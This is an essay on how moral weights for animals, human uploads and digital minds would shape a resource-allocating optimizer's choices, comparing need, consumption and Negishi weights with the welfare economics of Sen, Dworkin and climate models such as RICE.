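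Dearnaley agreed about uploads. He argued that giving every cheap copy its own vote and full moral weight would encourage "electoral-roll-stuffing", so either copying must be expensive or the copies must share one vote and one moral weight. For AIs, he asked how anyone would hold a superintelligence to its share if it could take everything. The question is fair because a weight restrains an optimizer only if the optimizer's objective includes it.

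He would rather build an AI that cares only about human welfare and doesn't want moral weight. If people insisted on giving it some, it would ask them to define its interests as a scaled copy of all humans' interests. He says this would make its moral weight meaningless, which is true if only humans have moral weight. If animals also have it, counting human welfare a second time shifts resources from animals to humans. He does cautiously support moral weight for poorly aligned AIs with humanlike behavior and roughly human abilities, if nobody can build safer ones.

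Shulman and Bostrom had already suggested that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. They also consider making reproduction harder. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they argue, governments would probably set quotas or require parents to set aside enough money to support each child. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later wrote in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds to support any cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

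Dividing a vote is much easier to defend than dividing moral weight. A thousand copies with identical opinions lose little by sharing one vote. But if all of them are in pain, dividing their moral weight counts their pain as no worse than one copy's. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. They also suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. On that principle, it is hard to see why a mind should count for a thousandth as much because someone copied it. They allow legal limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to discourage people from making them, but those limits don't require discounting the copies' suffering.

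Divided shares also give an optimizer the same incentives as species shares. It loses nothing by deleting 999 of a thousand equally happy copies, and it gains if the remaining copy can use the others' resources. Anyone who can copy a mind without permission can also dilute its claims. A company that made a million copies of someone's upload would leave the original person with about a millionth of a share.

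### Counting digital minds

The rule for uploads relies on biological people being slow and expensive to make. An AI model has no biological original, so a developer who wanted more shares could train more models. The designer would have to decide whether a slightly retrained model is new or a successor that shares the old model's moral weight. The commenter also asked Dearnaley about an emulated human who had never had a body, and so had no original to inherit a share from.

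Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe how hard it is to tell where one AI ends and another begins. They imagine a home assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and works with AIs from several other companies. The assistant and its copies might count as one agent, because they start out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Some of the other AIs might be separate agents or parts of a larger one.

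They are concerned with legal responsibility, and they propose corporations that humans own and AIs run. Each corporation would hold the money and computing power its AIs need. The AIs in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so over time each corporation would come to act like a single agent. This might work for lawsuits because splitting a corporation in two also splits its assets, but it would work badly for moral shares because the split would create a second share.

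*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) meets the same difficulty in counting AI individuals that people can clone or move between machines. Counting machines doesn't solve it, because one machine can run several models. An alternative is to estimate how many basic computations all the relevant systems perform, which doesn't require telling individuals apart. A designer who assigned moral weight by computation would no longer need to divide shares among copies, but a mind could then gain weight just by computing more.

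## Finding what the weights reward, in animals and in digital minds

If a mind gains moral weight by computing more, it has a reason to compute more, and its owner has a reason to make it do so. Any weight based on resources can create this incentive, but the effect depends on whose resource use it measures. Need weights follow the standard need of a being's kind, while consumption weights follow c, the resources an individual actually uses. Consumption weights are easier to apply because use can be metered and need cannot, but they reward every being for using more.

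### One enormous consumer

The one-species model shows how an optimizer would respond to consumption weights. The budget is again 1,000 times c0, the neutral level, and a being that receives c has welfare ln(c/c0). Now let its weight be c/c0. If R/c beings receive c each, the score is

(R/c) × (c/c0) × ln(c/c0) = 1,000 × ln(c/c0).

The number of beings has dropped out, so the score depends only on how well off each one is.

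| Resources per being (in units of c0) | Number of beings | Score with equal weights | Score with consumption weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.72 | 368 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 230 | 2,303 |
| 100 | 10 | 46 | 4,605 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 6,908 |

Under the new weights, the 368 beings that were best under equal weights together score 1,000, while one being that uses all the resources scores about 6,908. The rule was meant to stop the optimizer from filling the world with tiny minds, but it makes a single enormous consumer the better outcome.

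Consumption weights also reward inequality. If two beings get 6 c0 each, their combined score is 21.5. If one gets 10 c0 and the other 2 c0, it is 24.4. Taking resources from the poorer being lowers its welfare but also the weight on that welfare, and giving them to the richer being raises both its welfare and its weight.

Capping each being's welfare doesn't solve the problem. Suppose welfare stops rising at 2, which a being reaches with about 7.4 c0. The budget of 1,000 c0 could then bring 135 beings to that limit, for a score of 2,000. One being that used the whole budget would also score 2,000, even though it would be no happier than any of the 135.

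Consumption weights also fail to protect the species that needs more. The second species in the earlier model had a neutral point of 0.1 c0. Its members are happier than those of the first species at any given level of consumption, so the optimizer gives the whole budget to one member of the second species and scores about 9,210.

With need weights, each member of the first species counts ten times as much as each member of the second, regardless of how many resources any individual uses. The optimizer scores 3,680 whether it keeps 368 of the first species or 3,680 of the second.

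### Raising the measured need

Need weights work this way only if the optimizer can't influence what counts as a need. In *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, Dearnaley relies on average needs. If these are estimated in an obvious way, from what members of a species currently use, the weights become consumption weights again, because the optimizer decides how much they use.

Updating the weights less often can make things worse. Suppose a designer resets the weight every ten years to the average consumption of the previous decade. An optimizer that steadily keeps 368 beings scores about 1,000 per decade. It could instead spend one decade keeping a single being on the whole budget, which raises the next decade's weight to 1,000. If it can then breed or build beings quickly enough, it keeps 368 of them in that next decade and scores about 368,000. By alternating between one being and 368,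 the optimizer gets an average score more than 180 times as high as with a steady population.

An optimizer could also raise the measured need through breeding. Suppose moral weight follows body mass and energy is the limiting resource. An animal twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. If metabolic rate rises with mass to the power of 0.75, it uses only 4.8 times as much energy, so its score per watt is 68 percent higher. The optimizer would breed larger animals until their bodies stopped working well. If moral weight followed metabolic rate and phosphorus were scarce, it would instead favor animals that waste energy. A breed that burned twice as much energy without needing more phosphorus would double the score, although its members would be no better off. Dearnaley expects weights based on body weight or calories to create perverse incentives of this kind, which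 is one reason he prefers a priced basket of needs.

The basket is harder to manipulate through breeding but easier to manipulate through argument, because some of the needs in it, such as peace and quiet, can't be measured directly. Someone has to decide how much quiet a horse needs, and horse owners have a stake in the answer. Since overstating a kind's needs by 1 percent can win it the entire budget, advocates for every other kind would have to exaggerate too. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the figures could keep rising forever. Ants would do badly unless someone had a financial reason to exaggerate their needs.

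Weights that fall as a population grows reduce the reward for lobbying. If each kind's need weight is multiplied by P^(−k), where P is its population, overstating a kind's needs by 10 percent increases its population relative to the others by about 61 percent when k is 0.2 and by 21 percent when k is 0.5. This is much better than a winner-take-all contest, but a company that owned a billion digital minds would still find it worth hiring lobbyists. It could also change the minds themselves. People sometimes acquire expensive tastes, but a manufacturer can build them into its products and then truthfully report what those products need.

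### What a fixed table costs

A designer could avoid much of this by recording every kind's needs in a table on a certain date and never changing it. Overfeeding animals or breeding giants would then gain nothing, and lobbying would end once the table was final. But a fixed table would reward the optimizer for reducing the resources it takes to keep each being.

By the same arithmetic that favored giants, a person half the usual height would have an eighth of the mass and use about a fifth of the energy. If that person still had a full human weight, the optimizer could support nearly five times as many people and raise its score by the same factor. It would therefore breed smaller and smaller humans, as long as they stayed happy and still counted as human. Preventing this would require the table to define "human" in a way that a very capable optimizer couldn't exploit.

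Better technology has a similar effect. Take the earlier tie between ten large beings, with needs and weights of 100, and a thousand small ones, with needs and weights of 1. Suppose an invention halves the needs of the large beings. With a fixed table, 20 large beings score 2,000 against 1,000 for the small ones, and the small ones disappear. If the designer updates the table, the weight of a large being falls to 50 and the tie returns. But 20 large beings then score 1,000, the same as ten did before the invention. The optimizer would then have no reason to develop anything that reduced a being's needs, such as a better crop or a cure for a disease that takes many resources to treat.

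One compromise is to weight each being by what it uses, up to the standard need of its kind. In the one-species model, this has the attractive result that the designer can choose a comfortable standard of living and get it. If the standard need is 10 c0, the best outcome is 100 beings with 10 c0 each and a welfare of 2.3. Breeding giants or dwarfs gains nothing either. But below the standard, the rule works just like consumption weights, so in a shortage the optimizer would take from the hungriest first. If there are only 12 c0 for two beings, giving one of them 10 and the other 2 still beats giving them 6 each.

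### The same program on two chips

Animals' energy needs change slowly, over generations of evolution or breeding, but a digital mind's can change overnight. Suppose the owner of a conscious program moves it from an old chip that draws 100 watts to a new one that draws 10, and its thoughts and feelings stay the same. If moral weight is proportional to energy use, the program now has a tenth of its former weight, and an optimizer would relieve the pain of one mind on an old chip rather than that of nine identical minds on new ones.

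If energy were the limiting resource, the optimizer would gain nothing by choosing one chip over the other, since ten minds on new chips would score the same as one on an old chip. If chips were scarce and electricity plentiful, it would choose the old ones, because a thousand of them would score ten times as much as a thousand new ones running the same minds.

Weights based on hardware have the same problem. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley leaves open whether an upload would emulate every synapse or statistically simulate a person's behavior from gigabytes, terabytes or petabytes of data. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so if weight followed memory, two convincing versions of one person could differ in weight by a factor of a million. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the brain's cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as everyone else and to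 have the same moral status. Under such a weighting, an upload that switched off its visual system to save memory would lose moral weight.

They rule this out by holding that neither what a mind is made of nor how it came to exist in itself affects its moral status. A defender of need weights could reply that the weights are meant to control an optimizer, not to measure moral status. This is roughly Dearnaley's position on animals. It is harder to hold for uploads, because they could read the table of weights and resent it.

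The alternative is to give an upload the same weight as a biological human. But if an upload needed a thousandth of the resources, the optimizer would get a thousand times the score from uploads for the same resources, and it would favor them over biological humans as it did ants.

Counting computation instead of energy or hardware doesn't help much. Tomasik compares a computer built from Lego with a machine made of individual atoms that performs the same operations. His intuition is that minds running on the two would matter about equally because they would run the same algorithm. But two programs can do the same job with very different amounts of computation. Sorting a thousand items can take about 500,000 comparisons with bubble sort, while quicksort takes about 11,000 on average. Tomasik doesn't think a mind should count for more in proportion to how inefficient its algorithms are.

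An extreme case is the "China brain", in which a billion people pass signals to one another so that together they act as one mind. Tomasik is tempted to say that if this mind did roughly what a human brain does, it would matter about as much as one person, in addition to the people who make it up. Need weights would give it a billion times the weight of a person, because keeping it going means keeping a billion people alive. They would also count the same food twice, once for the people and once for the mind.

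### Does a thicker wire hold more experience?

Energy and hardware weights would be easier to defend if a physically larger computer produced more experience when running the same program. In the best-known thought experiment on this, from *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind in a simulated world. First, he pictures a plane running lengthwise through each wire, with no current crossing it. Then he slides a thin insulator into that plane, and does the same with every memory register and logic gate. Finally, he moves the two halves far apart, leaving two computers that run the same program in step.

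Someone who thinks size matters can argue that sliding in the insulator was too small a change to double the amount of experience. If so, each half must hold half as much experience as the original computer, and experience is proportional to size.

Bostrom disagrees. He first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, even if nobody could tell the experiences apart. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm. So the second mind must appear somewhere in the sequence. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the halves already work independently by the time he separates them, so the second mind must appear when he inserts the insulator. Before that, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would send current through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond on its own if it received different inputs. Bostrom thinks this independence creates the second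 mind and the thickness of the wires is irrelevant. Tomasik leans the same way.

If Bostrom is right, neither the total weight by hardware nor the total weight by energy changes when the number of minds does. The amount of copper never changes, so the total weight by hardware stays the same while the number of minds doubles. Energy use changes only at the last step, when he turns up the power so that each half has the same voltage and current as the original computer. The total weight by energy then doubles, even though, on his account, nothing happens to either mind at that step.

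The experiment also shows why a designer might want such weights. Under equal weights, an optimizer that accepted Bostrom's argument could multiply minds with almost no extra resources by sliding insulators into thick wires. Twenty rounds would turn one computer into more than a million. Hardware weights remove this incentive because each half gets half the weight. But they also mean that the resulting million minds would together count as one, even if all of them were in pain.

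Bostrom argues that adding spare parts isn't enough to create a second mind. If an engineer doubles every logic gate but joins the outputs again after each one, the two halves never work independently, and a single gate is too simple to have any experience of its own. The amount of experience increases only when a separate stretch of circuitry is large enough, and stays separate for long enough, to support some by itself. He also argues that a computer with unreliable parts could produce a fraction of a mind, say 0.85 of one, even if it happened to run the program perfectly. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. On this view, using more energy to make the parts reliable could add experience, but only up to a total of one mind, which is reached when the parts are fully reliable.

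Paul Almond, a former programmer and computing teacher, thinks redundancy does matter. He defended this in the comments on *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), a forum post by steven0461 that links to Almond's essays. In his example, you know you are a simulation about to open a box. A billion identical simulations of you will find a red ball, and a single different one will find a blue ball. Almond thinks you should expect red, because there are more ways for you to be in that situation. He then considers combining the red-ball computers. He thinks a more redundant machine is more likely to be the one producing your experiences, and that we should value it more.

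One commenter, loqi, doubted that it makes sense to ask which computer a mind is on when several run it identically. In loqi's view, if a person is copied and the copies see different balls, that person will in a sense see both. Others hold that identical copies don't count separately, which would make red and blue equally likely. Almond replied that "identical" is hard to define. A switch might represent the same digit with 11.964 volts in one computer and 11.985 in another, and we don't have to ignore the difference. If such tiny differences make two programs distinct, then counting only distinct programs gives very different odds depending on how closely we look.

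Almond's reply shows a difficulty in counting copies, but a designer should be wary of building on his theory. He also thinks a mind counts for less if it is harder to find in the physical activity of its computer. If a mind gradually encrypted itself, it would notice no change, yet he would say it existed less and less. An upload that valued its privacy could lose most of its moral weight by encrypting itself. Even if redundancy matters, much of the energy a bad chip wastes escapes as heat without duplicating anything.

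### Minds that get more from each resource

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, which in the selection rule means a high ratio of u to c. A super-patient is a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans, which means a high w. They mostly discuss super-beneficiaries, since many people deny that anything could have a higher status than a human. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, and think it very likely that at least one would work.

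If need weights set a being's weight w equal to the resources c it uses, then w × u / c reduces to its welfare u. The optimizer then picks whichever being has the most welfare, regardless of resource use. Need weights therefore block the routes that work by lowering resource use, but not those that work by raising welfare. Dearnaley's rescaling, which assigns the same value to every being's best possible state, blocks some of the routes that remain.

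| Route | Need weights alone | Need weights and rescaled welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Blocked per unit of resource | Blocked per unit of resource |
| Low cost of living | Blocked if the table is up to date | Blocked if the table is up to date |
| Fast thinking | Open, and stronger than before | Blocked if welfare is counted by the clock |
| More of life spent in pleasure | Open | Open |
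| More intense pleasure | Open | Blocked |
| Preferences that are easy to satisfy | Open | Open |
| Very strong preferences | Open | Blocked |
| Superhuman achievement or friendship | Open | Blocked |
| A larger mind | Open, and stronger than before | Blocked |

Low living costs are the easiest case. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so a need weight of 1/120 for each digital mind cancels the advantage. But computing costs fall quickly. If they halved every two years, a table of weights that was exact on January 1 would be off by 1 percent by January 12, which is enough for an optimizer to give the digital minds the whole budget.

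Need weights stop an optimizer from preferring a thousand small minds to one large one that uses the same resources, but they don't stop a population from growing and claiming more resources. Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for a universal basic income. Suppose a government has a million units a year to give to 1,000 humans, who need 100 units each, and 900,000 digital minds, which need 1 unit each. Equal payments come to about 1.1 units, and the humans starve. Payments in proportion to need meet everyone's needs exactly. But if the digital minds then each copy themselves once, the same rule meets only 53 percent of everyone's needs. Software can copy itself quickly, so need-based payments would also require a limit on reproduction.

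Need weights make things worse when minds can run at different speeds. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware, and they argue that well-being should be counted in subjective time. Up to a point, doubling a mind's speed takes about twice as much hardware. A mind running a thousand times faster therefore has a thousand times as much welfare per calendar year but uses a thousand times as much hardware, so under equal weights it has no advantage. Under need weights based on hardware, its weight is also a thousand times higher. It then scores a million times as much for a thousand times the hardware, and the optimizer puts all its hardware into the fastest minds it can build. Even if extreme speeds take disproportionately more hardware, the optimizer would still favor them, because using more hardware also raises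 a mind's weight.

The designer can fix this by measuring need per subjective year, or by measuring both need and welfare in clock time. The choice depends on whether subjective time matters in itself. Mogensen doubts that it does, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the question as open.

Larger minds cause the same problem. Suppose welfare grows with the square root of the resources a mind uses. A mind that uses a million times as much as another then has a thousand times its welfare. Per unit of resource, the smaller mind's welfare counts a thousand times as much as the larger one's under equal weights, and a thousandth as much under need weights. The larger mind is like the enormous consumer, except that it has its own table entry and actually needs everything it uses. A fixed table can't rule it out, because the table lists only kinds that existed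 when someone wrote it, and refusing to add new kinds would leave every new mind with no weight.

Rescaling would stop both of these, but it wouldn't stop the optimizer from favoring a mind that spends more of its life near the top of its range. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution limits human pleasure. Food is a delight mainly when we're hungry, and most other pleasures fade as we get bored. An engineered mind could lack these limits. If a human life averages 70 percent of the way to its best possible state and an engineered one averages 95 percent, the engineered mind scores 36 percent more per unit of resource and gets all the resources. A mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist would have the same advantage, if getting what it wants is enough for welfare. The designer could lower the weights of happier kinds to restore the tie. But if the weights kept adjusting,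 making a whole kind happier would never raise the score, so the optimizer would have no reason to do it.

More intense pleasures are possible too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a fire can end an animal's whole reproductive future in moments, while no single meal or mating matters as much per second. Engineers could build minds whose joys were at least as strong as the worst torments. Rescaling would stop such minds from taking all the resources. But it reduces the weight of suffering as well as pleasure, so if a mind were built to feel everything a hundred times as strongly as a human, the weight of its agony would also be divided by a hundred.

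## Testing the weights against welfare economics

Most of the failures so far have come from letting the optimizer determine which beings exist. Need weights do much better when the population is fixed and the optimizer only distributes resources. Economists have worked on that distribution problem since the nineteenth century, and some use very similar weights.

### Equal welfare for a fixed population

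Suppose a being's welfare depends only on how fully its needs are met. If it gets resources c and its kind has a standard need s, its welfare is f(c/s), with the same function f for every kind. A human and an ant that each get twice what they need are then equally well off. We also assume f is concave, so each further rise in c/s adds less welfare than the last.

When the optimizer has found the best way to share a budget R, one more unit of resource must add the same amount to the score wherever it goes. Otherwise the optimizer could gain by moving a unit from one being to another. One more unit raises a being's c/s by 1/s, so it adds

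w × f′(c/s) / s

to the score, where f′ is the slope of f. With need weights, w = s, and this reduces to f′(c/s). The slope falls steadily as c/s rises, so it can be the same for everyone only if c/s is the same for everyone. Each being therefore gets the same multiple of its need, and all of them have the same welfare.

Under equal weights, the s in the denominator stays. If f is the natural logarithm, its slope at c/s is s/c, so the expression becomes 1/c and the optimizer gives every being the same amount of resources. Suppose an ant needs 1 unit for a neutral life, a human needs ten million, and there are two and a half million ants per human. The total need is then 12.5 million units per human. If the budget is twice that, everyone gets twice what they need under need weights. Under equal weights, everyone gets 10 units, which is ten times what an ant needs and a millionth of what a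 human needs.

Other curves change the result under equal weights. If welfare is the square root of c/s, the human gets a ten-millionth as much as the ant. If returns diminish faster than under the logarithm, with welfare equal to −s/c, the human gets about 3,200 times as much as the ant, which is still far too little. Need weights give the same answer for all three curves, so the designer doesn't have to know how quickly returns diminish.

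The best case for need weights is that they serve the aim of meeting everyone's needs to the same degree. Dearnaley could find no moral intuition that supports the weights, but many people would recognize that aim as fair.

A designer can get equal welfare without weights, though. Amartya Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) describes leximin, a rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off and breaks ties by looking at the second worst off, then the third, and so on. For our fixed population, leximin also gives everyone the same multiple of their need.

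The two rules differ when a choice doesn't involve sharing resources. If an optimizer could spare either one human or nine million ants the same pain without using any resources, need weights would favor the human and leximin would favor the ants. Leximin also has a serious drawback, since it would sacrifice a great deal of comfort elsewhere to help the worst-off being slightly. But the comparison shows that need weights are a roundabout way to reach equality, with side effects on every other decision.

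### Weights that keep everyone where they are

Some models of climate policy divide the world into regions and choose how far each should cut its emissions. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) introduced one of the best known, RICE, with ten regions and logarithmic welfare. If such a model weights everyone's welfare equally, its optimization would favor moving resources from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, because a dollar adds more welfare in a poor region. The modelers wanted advice for a world in which governments were not going to equalize incomes.

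They relied on a theorem that Takashi Negishi published in 1960. Under certain conditions, the outcome of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, provided that the weights leave each person within their own budget. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility, the extra welfare they would get from one more unit of consumption. When welfare is the logarithm of consumption c, marginal utility is 1/c, so the Negishi weight is c.

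Take two people who consume 90 and 10. Their weights are 90 and 10, and if the first gets x out of the total of 100, the score is

90 × ln(x) + 10 × ln(100 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 90/x = 10/(100 − x), so x is 90 and the distribution stays as it was. Moving one unit from the richer person to the poorer one would raise the plain sum of their welfare by about 0.08 but lower the weighted sum by about 0.05. Equal weights would give each of them 50. Negishi weights make any starting distribution optimal. If the two had started with 99 and 1, the weights would have been 99 and 1, and that distribution would have been optimal too.

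Modelers first run the model without weights or transfers between regions and calculate each region's marginal utility in each period. They then use the inverses of these values as fixed weights in a second run. Nordhaus and Yang had tried giving each region one weight for all periods, but this produced huge flows of capital between regions. They limited the flows and recalculated the weights for every period, so that emitting carbon would have the same price everywhere.

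The weights can differ a great deal. In RICE's figures for 1990, income per person in China was 2 percent of the American level at market exchange rates, so a Chinese person's welfare would have had roughly a fiftieth of the weight of an American's. Simon Lang (2025) finds in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* that a later version of RICE gives Africans about a seventieth of the weight of Americans in 2025. In that version, the returns to consumption diminish faster than under logarithmic utility and the Negishi weight is consumption to the power of 1.5, so a 17-fold gap in consumption produces a 70-fold gap in moral weight.

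### The dispute over Negishi weights

The economist Elizabeth Stanton (2010) objects in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* that these models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions, and that most people who use the results don't know this. Modelers tend to describe the weights in technical language, as a way of equalizing the "shadow price of capital".

She also finds that the models treat generations and regions inconsistently. They assume that a dollar means more to the poor and that people in the future will be richer, so a million dollars lost to emission cuts today lowers welfare more than a million dollars of climate damage later. This is an argument for cutting less now. By the same reasoning, a million dollars of damage should matter more in a poor region than in a rich one, but the weights cancel that difference.

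Nordhaus and Yang deny that their weights are "a brief for the existing international distribution" of income. They start from that distribution because they want to know how climate policies would change the world as it is. Lang quotes later work in which Nordhaus says that if the starting distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic", a way of computing what markets would do. Stanton quotes another group of modelers who worried that without the weights, climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

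These are reasonable defenses of a forecasting tool, as long as nobody mistakes its output for the best policy. They don't help someone designing an optimizer, because an optimizer acts on its objective. A weight meant only to describe present conditions would lead the optimizer to preserve them.

Political limits on redistribution are also a weak reason for the weights. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article argues that even if global redistribution can't happen, good policies still give everyone's welfare equal weight. Lang shows how a model can do this by keeping the weights equal and treating the ban on transfers as a separate constraint, so the optimizer still looks for other ways to help the poor. Stanton doubts that the ban is realistic, since rich countries already give aid and forgive debts. She would accept Negishi weights if modelers published results with and without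 them, or explained clearly what the weights do. She also suggests maximizing money instead of welfare, which would at least ignore diminishing returns consistently.

Lang reports findings by other economists that recalculating the weights for every period also distorts how much each region saves, because it changes how much the region's future consumption counts in the model relative to its present consumption. Weights that stay constant over time don't cause this distortion.

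### What the weights do to carbon prices

Lang ran RICE with Negishi weights and with equal weights, ruling out transfers between regions in every case. The table shows his results when the model discounts future welfare by 1.5 percent a year.

| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one world price | Equal weights, a price for each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025, per tonne of CO2 | $25 | $29 | $5 in Africa to $338 in the US |
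| Total emissions compared with Negishi weights | – | 5% lower | 21% lower |
| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |

With a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the single world price is $100 under Negishi weights and $121 under equal weights.

Africa accounts for most of the difference between the two single prices. It is the poorest region in the model, suffers the most damage relative to the size of its economy and has the fastest-growing population. If each region could set the world price to suit itself, Africa would choose $64, the United States $30 and Russia $7. When Lang removed Africa from the equally weighted sum, the best price was almost the same as under Negishi weights. Under some simplifying assumptions, he shows that Negishi weights average the regions' preferred prices by wealth. Equal weights come close to averaging them by population. So equal weights would lower the price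 if warming did poor regions little harm and expensive fuel did them a lot.

Other economists use equity weights, which multiply money rather than welfare. They give more weight to a poor person's dollar because it buys more welfare, while everyone's welfare still counts equally. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) applied such weights to the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more tonne of CO2. They followed guidelines that the US government issued in November 2023, which allowed agencies to weight each group by

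(group's median income / US median income)^(−1.4).

A group with half the US median income gets a weight of about 2.6. Most of the harm from climate change falls on people poorer than the typical American, so the weights raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. The weighted cost was more than $1,300 a tonne at a discount rate of 0.1 percent on future welfare.

An eightfold increase is much larger than Lang's 15 percent, mainly because the two calculations differ in who pays. A single world price also makes energy more expensive for poor people, so equal weights increase the importance of both the costs and the benefits. The weighted social cost of carbon expresses the harm to everyone in a typical American's dollars, so it is suitable for judging costs that Americans pay. Lang's most comparable figure is the $338 that Americans would pay if prices could differ, more than thirteen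 times the price under Negishi weights.

Prest and colleagues point out that the dollar figure would change if they measured incomes against Germany's instead. But the choice of reference wouldn't change which policies pass if analysts weighted all the costs and benefits the same way.

### Which side need weights fall on

Need weights are the Negishi weights of a world in which everyone already consumes in proportion to need. Negishi weights are proportional to the inverse of marginal utility. When welfare is f(c/s), where c is a being's consumption and s is its need, marginal utility is f′(c/s)/s. If c/s is the same for everyone, so is f′(c/s), and the inverse of marginal utility is proportional to s. Both kinds of weight make a chosen distribution optimal, and they differ morally in which distribution someone chose.

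Among humans, need weights are consistent with Stanton's position. The people who consume 90 and 10 units belong to the same species and have the same standard need, so they get equal weights and 50 units each. Consumption weights start at 90 and 10, as Negishi weights do. Negishi weights stay fixed while the optimizer works, which preserves the present distribution, but a consumption weight rises with whatever the optimizer gives its holder, which leads to one enormous consumer.

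Between species, the answer depends on where the designer gets the figures for s. Suppose a dog and a pig have the same needs, but the dog's owner spends 90 units on it and a farmer spends 10 on the pig. If the designer estimated needs from what biologists know about healthy animals, the two would get equal weights and the optimizer would spend 50 on each. If the designer used average spending instead, the weights would be 90 and 10, and the optimizer would keep spending 10 on the pig because the farmer had.

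Weighting moral claims by Dearnaley's simple measure, average calorie intake over a lifetime, could mean treating farmed chickens' early deaths as evidence that they need little. Farms kill most chickens raised for meat when they are only weeks old, so their average lifetime intake is tiny.

Weighting by total footprint raises the same difficulty for humans, whose weight rises about 18-fold when it includes the energy they use through technology. Part of that increase reflects what people need to live decently, and part reflects their control of most of the world's fuel and machinery. The second part preserves an existing advantage, as Stanton says Negishi weights do for rich regions.

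### People who get less from the same resources

Sen's lecture includes a well-known objection to maximizing total welfare. He imagines a disabled person, A, who gets half as much utility from any level of income as B, a "pleasure-wizard". If the two share a fixed income, a utilitarian gives more of it to B, who gets more utility from it. A then has less income as well as less utility from any given income. Sen accepts that extra income could help some disabled people more than it would help others, and that a utilitarian would then give them more, but he points out that nothing guarantees this.

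Ordinary utilitarianism leads to equal welfare when everyone gets the same welfare from the same income. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity". Need weights lead to equal welfare by a similar coincidence, when beings differ only in how much they need. They may not do so if beings also differ in how much welfare they get once their needs are met.

The next table compares these two kinds of disadvantage, using made-up numbers. A and B share 12 units, and B's welfare is ln(c). In the first three rows A's welfare is half of ln(c), as in Sen's example. In the last three it is ln(c/3), so A needs three times as much as B to be equally well off.

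| A's disadvantage | A's weight, if B's is 1 | Resources of A and B | Welfare of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the welfare | 1 | 4 and 8 | 0.69 and 2.08 |
| Half the welfare | 3 | 7.2 and 4.8 | 0.99 and 1.57 |
| Half the welfare | 6 | 9 and 3 | 1.10 and 1.10 |
| Three times the need | 1 | 6 and 6 | 0.69 and 1.79 |
| Three times the need | 3 | 9 and 3 | 1.10 and 1.10 |
| Three times the need | 6 | 10.3 and 1.7 | 1.23 and 0.54 |

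In both cases A needs 9 units to be as well off as B is with 3, so a designer might give A three times B's weight. This is exactly right for the second kind of disadvantage, but the first kind requires six times B's weight.

Dearnaley's rescaling seems to solve this by stretching A's scale until A's welfare is also ln(c). The optimizer would then give each of them 6 units and record them as equally well off, although on the original scale A's welfare would be 0.90 and B's would be 1.79. Sen criticizes a similar move, defining utility so that it already reflects how much each person's gains ought to matter. He says that few people would object to maximizing the sum of such utilities, because that goal would have so little content. If the numbers are supposed to describe how well people's lives are going, rescaling can hide the disadvantage that the weights were meant to correct.

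Need weights also don't help A if A and B are both human, because every member of a species gets the same weight. A's weight is then 1, and the first and fourth rows apply. A person who is bad at turning resources into welfare therefore gets no protection, although a species with the same problem would. A designer could give each individual a separate need weight, but someone would then have to establish what billions of individuals need without simply measuring what they use.

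### Expensive tastes

Even with perfect information about individuals, the designer would have to decide which needs should count. In *What Is Equality?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) imagines a wealthy man writing his will. He has five children: one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes, a would-be politician, a poet who needs little, and a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he must leave more to the blind child than to the poet, but he must also leave more to the playboy, who is miserable without champagne. Most people accept giving extra to the blind child but resist giving it to the playboy. The politician and the sculptor fall somewhere in between.

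Dworkin considers compromises in which the father aims for equal welfare but ignores differences that come from tastes, or corrects only those that come from disabilities. Both require him to know how much of each child's unhappiness comes from each source. Dworkin sets that difficulty aside because he is asking whether equal welfare is the right goal even in principle. He concludes that it isn't and prefers a version of equality of resources.

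Humans didn't choose bodies that need ten million times as much energy as an ant's. That part of the human weight is like the blind child's claim, and so is the energy people use to heat their homes in winter or run hospitals. Energy for a second home is more like champagne. Much of the rest is hard to classify. People who drive an hour to work may not enjoy it, and their city may have been built around cars long before they were born.

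Giving every human the same weight prevents the playboy from gaining an advantage over the poet, but it doesn't prevent him from gaining one over other species. If most people acquired a taste for champagne and the designer estimated human needs from average use, the weight of every human would go up, including the poet's, and animals would get less. To prevent this, the designer would have to decide how much a good human life requires, regardless of what people consume.

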